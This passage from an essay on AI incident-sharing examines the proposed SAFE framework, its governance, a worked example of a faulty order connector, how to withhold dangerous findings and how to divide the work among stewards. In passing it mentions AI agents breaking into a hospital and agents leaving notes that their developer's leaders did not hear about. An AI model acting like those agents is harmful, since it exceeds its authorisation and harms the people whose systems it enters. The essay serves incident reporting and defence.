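The deadlines are fairly strict, but they would not have changed much in the summer of 2026. Anthropic identified three incidents on Friday 24 July and published its account on Thursday 30 July, four business days later. OpenAI went public the day after it connected its agents to Hugging Face. The long delays came before the companies knew about the incidents. Anthropic took until August to find an incident from January. No reporting deadline can start before somebody has looked, so SAFE would need a duty to search for incidents as well as a duty to report them.

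Publication under the 30-day rule is also subject to security, legal and investigative limits, and a company facing a lawsuit could nearly always cite one of them. SAFE could more easily publish other material, such as tests that any company could run and rules for detecting a particular attack.

SAFE offers no safe harbour to companies that report something damaging. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Security teams, who are used to exchanging threat intelligence, may well want to, but their companies' lawyers may be less willing to share a written account of an agent breaking into a hospital.

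The alliance had more than 120 member organisations in August. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* lists Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral among them, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies whose agents had prompted the proposal. The Linux Foundation took over responsibility for the alliance on 2 September, so a dominant chipmaker no longer runs an exchange that is meant to be neutral.

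The Open Secure AI Alliance does not appear to have adopted a final version of SAFE or begun taking reports yet. Virtualization Review's *Nvidia founded Open Secure AI Alliance moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) still described SAFE as a proposed framework in September. After the move, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* continued to invite comments on it.

### A public institution at the centre

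Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, supports SAFE but objects to its governance. He argues in CircleID that the confidential system to which he once reported his own mistake works because it is run by NASA, a public body that neither regulates pilots nor sells them anything. The SAFE draft has no equivalent body. Participating organisations would run the exchange, and governments could attend only as observers.

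Accascina compares this with the internet's system of names and addresses. The US government began handing its coordination to a private body, ICANN, in 1998. ICANN had the speed and expertise to do the work, but disputes about its legitimacy continued until the United States gave up its remaining role in 2016. Accascina fears that SAFE's founders will similarly settle what counts as an incident before most countries have any say. He wants public institutions such as the OECD to help design the categories, tests and data formats, but without a veto or access to confidential reports.

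The main argument for letting industry go first is speed. SAFE's draft appeared about a week after the alliance formed, whereas the government's AI-ISAC still had no timeline seven months after its announcement. Companies also have the logs and the engineers. Accascina accepts all this and wants the alliance to keep building. When a reader asked what SAFE could offer without the independent view that radar gives air traffic controllers, he replied that a common system of record would be better than none.

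His aviation example is better evidence for a public steward than for an international one, since NASA is an American agency. But the modest role he proposes for international bodies would require very little from SAFE, and the founders have given no good reason to leave them out. Adding them would be harder after members had spent a year sorting incidents into their own categories.

### From 400 chairs to a public lesson

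A steward's choice of partners matters most after it finds a problem. Suppose cancelled orders rise in the same week at several companies that sell purchasing assistants. The assistants run on models from different developers, so the steward suspects a shared component. It asks each company to count the orders that were ten times too large and group them by the version of each tool involved.

The answers point to a free program, here called the connector, that passes orders from an assistant to a supplier. Customers cancel 30 in every 10,000 orders made with its latest version, compared with three in every 10,000 made with older versions. One company repeats the chair order with a fictional office and finds the cause. Some models write the quantity as "40.0", and the new connector drops the decimal point, which turns 40 chairs into 400.

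That test verifies the finding and contains no customer's data. The steward can now send a private warning with a temporary remedy, either returning to the old version or having a person confirm large orders. The warning also has to reach the volunteers who maintain the connector and the companies outside the pool that use it, none of whom signed the membership contract.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) found in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations about one flaw might need a day or more to complete all their forms. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system released in July 2026, lets the researcher describe the flaw once. The system suggests which developers, security coordinators and incident databases the flaw affects, and the researcher chooses among them. It then produces the report in a format that each recipient's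 software can read.

The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only those that apply. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) recommends the same approach for a proposed national AI incident hub, which would allow as much information as possible but require very little. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) adds that developers should promise not to pursue researchers who test their products in good faith, because terms of service that ban reverse engineering can deter such testing.

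FLARE-AI is still a demonstration, and only a few organisations receive reports directly from it. It delivers reports but does not verify them or make anyone respond. But a steward could use its design to send one verified finding to all affected parties, including those outside the pool.

The connector's maintainers then correct the fault, but each company must install the new version. A month later, the steward finds that cancellations on orders through the connector have fallen from 30 to 11.1 per 10,000. This figure has two quite different explanations. If the repair works perfectly but only 70% of orders go through the corrected version, the rate is

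0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 30 = 11.1

If everybody has installed the new version but it prevents only 70% of the extra cancellations, the rate is

3 + 0.3 × (30 − 3) = 11.1

The steward should chase companies that have not updated if they account for the remaining cancellations, but the maintainers need to write a better repair if cancellations continue after the update. The steward cannot distinguish these cases using only the total number of cancellations, and needs the rate for each version. Every contributor therefore has to record tool versions from the start.

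Once most companies have updated, the steward can publish the lesson, with a list of the faulty versions, a description of the error and the fictional chair order as a test. The steward would not need to tell outsiders which companies had ordered too much furniture.

### Flaws too dangerous to publish

A steward can safely describe a dropped decimal point in public, but not a prompt that makes several models help with a biological weapon. Even a private warning about such a prompt carries a risk. If the steward sends the full prompt to 12 organisations and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. Most recipients should get only what they need to check their own products. For example, the steward could test the prompt on their products for them and report whether it worked.

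The software industry usually delays publishing dangerous flaws. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that helps researchers report vulnerabilities, normally publishes them 45 days after telling the manufacturer, whether or not a fix is ready. The deadline gives the manufacturer a reason to hurry. A fixed deadline suits AI less well, because a developer may block one wording of a prompt while others still work. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so there may never be a safe date to publish how to exploit some flaws.

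However, the steward can usually publish something. For example, it could announce that a class of safeguards fails against a certain kind of request, without revealing the request, so that a hospital or bank knows not to rely on those safeguards.

Someone has to decide which findings to withhold, and the company with the flaw has an interest in secrecy. Accascina would let the company correct errors and point out specific dangers, but not be the sole judge of publication. In his view, exceptions to publishing should be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. A pool could give these decisions to a small panel that included a security specialist, a representative of the public and someone from a company the flaw did not affect. Each decision to withhold would expire after, say, 90 days unless the panel renewed it and recorded why.

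For weapons-related findings, the panel would need advice from a government laboratory that can judge the danger, such as CAISI or the UK institute. These bodies should not make the final decision on every finding, because a government may want to keep a flaw secret so that its own spies can use it.

### When a member does nothing

A software company might ignore the warning about the connector. It may have a good reason, such as an update that breaks another part of its product, or it may have decided that a few hundred surplus chairs cost less than an engineer's time. ASIAS cannot overrule an airline, and the Denver case shows how long a known hazard can persist when the fix is expensive.

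Expulsion is a weak penalty. The expelled company loses access to benchmarks, but the pool loses that company's data and can no longer check whether it fixes the fault. If company A is the offender, expelling it would remove 90% of the sessions. Companies that voted to expel a competitor might also have to defend the decision under competition law.

America's nuclear industry found a better way to put pressure on its members. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, it created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body that inspects plants and shares lessons between them. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute judged the owner's recovery plan inadequate and took its criticism to the company's board. The company's president and chairman left soon afterwards. A private steward could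 apply this pressure only because the regulator had already closed the plant and every other operator feared that another accident would hurt the whole industry.

AI developers may come to share that fear, but a pool should not rely on it. Its contract could set out in advance what happens after a serious warning:

1. The member replies within a fixed time and either describes its repair or explains in writing why it will not make one.
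2. If the steward finds the answer inadequate, it writes to the member's board.
3. If people remain in danger after a further deadline, it warns the customers affected or an authority that can act.

The last step breaks the promise of confidentiality, so it should apply only to a continuing risk of serious harm. The FAA's rules have a similar exception for uncorrected hazards. Members would know the rule when they joined. A company should not have the right to ignore a serious danger in private, though some lawyers would object to the rule.

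The steward's letters would put some pressure on members even without this rule. An injured customer might one day obtain a written warning, which makes lawyers nervous about joining a pool but also makes it risky for a member to do nothing about the warning. A law that made such letters privileged would therefore weaken one of the steward's few sources of pressure. The law could limit this effect by withdrawing the privilege from any warning that a company had ignored past the deadline.

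### One steward or several

A successful steward would attract hackers trying to steal its data. In January 2024, hackers whom MITRE linked to a foreign state broke into one of its research networks through previously unknown flaws in a widely used remote-access product. MITRE is unusually good at security, so a new non-profit should expect to be breached at some point.

The design of the pool determines how bad a breach would be. Suppose six developers and the steward each have an independent 2% chance of a serious breach in a year. If the steward keeps copies of all the developers' records in a central store, each developer's data can leak from two places, so its annual risk rises from 2% to about 4%. The chance of all six developers' records leaking at once rises from practically nothing to about 2%.

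Federated queries avoid most of that extra risk because the conversations stay where they are. The steward would still hold session counts and a list of flaws that companies had not yet repaired, and an attacker would probably prefer the list. The steward should store that list separately, restrict each entry to the few people working on that case, and delete the technical details after the repair.

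Governments can take the pool's data by court order and may forbid the steward to tell anybody. A contract can require the steward to challenge excessive demands and notify contributors whenever the law allows, but it can't override a valid order. Holding little data is a more reliable protection. Two bodies in different countries could also use a secret random number to split a sensitive figure into two parts, as in secure aggregation, so that neither part would reveal anything alone. A thief with a 2% chance of breaking into each body would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of getting both parts, provided that the two bodies did not use the same vulnerable software.

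Dividing the work as well as the data would let each candidate do what it is good at. One possible division looks like this.

| Task | Suitable body | What it would see |
|---|---|---|
| Run queries and calculate failure rates | MITRE or a new non-profit | Session counts and coded reports |
| Exchange warnings about attacks | Frontier Model Forum, with more members | Network addresses, stolen credentials and hashed prompts |
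| Reproduce dangerous failures | CAISI or the UK institute | Test cases and the models that developers lend |
| Choose repairs and set deadlines | A joint board of developers, deployers and public representatives | Findings without company names |
| Maintain definitions and spread public lessons | OECD | Approved summaries |

ASIAS already separates some of these roles. MITRE analyses the data and CAST chooses the remedies, so the people who know which company failed do not decide how it must respond. The separation also lets the pool replace one body without starting again, which would be useful if a government cut MITRE's funding.

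Involving five organisations on two continents would cause delay and confusion about who is responsible. Even inside OpenAI, one team discovered the agents' notes in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage were not alerted. Each of the five could even more easily assume that another was dealing with a warning.

A single register of open findings would reduce this danger. The body that runs the queries would keep it, and each entry would name one person to take the next step and set a deadline for it. If that person missed the deadline, the case would go automatically to the joint board. A pilot that shared only weekly counts could manage with the register, the board and one technical steward. The pool could add the other bodies when its findings required them.
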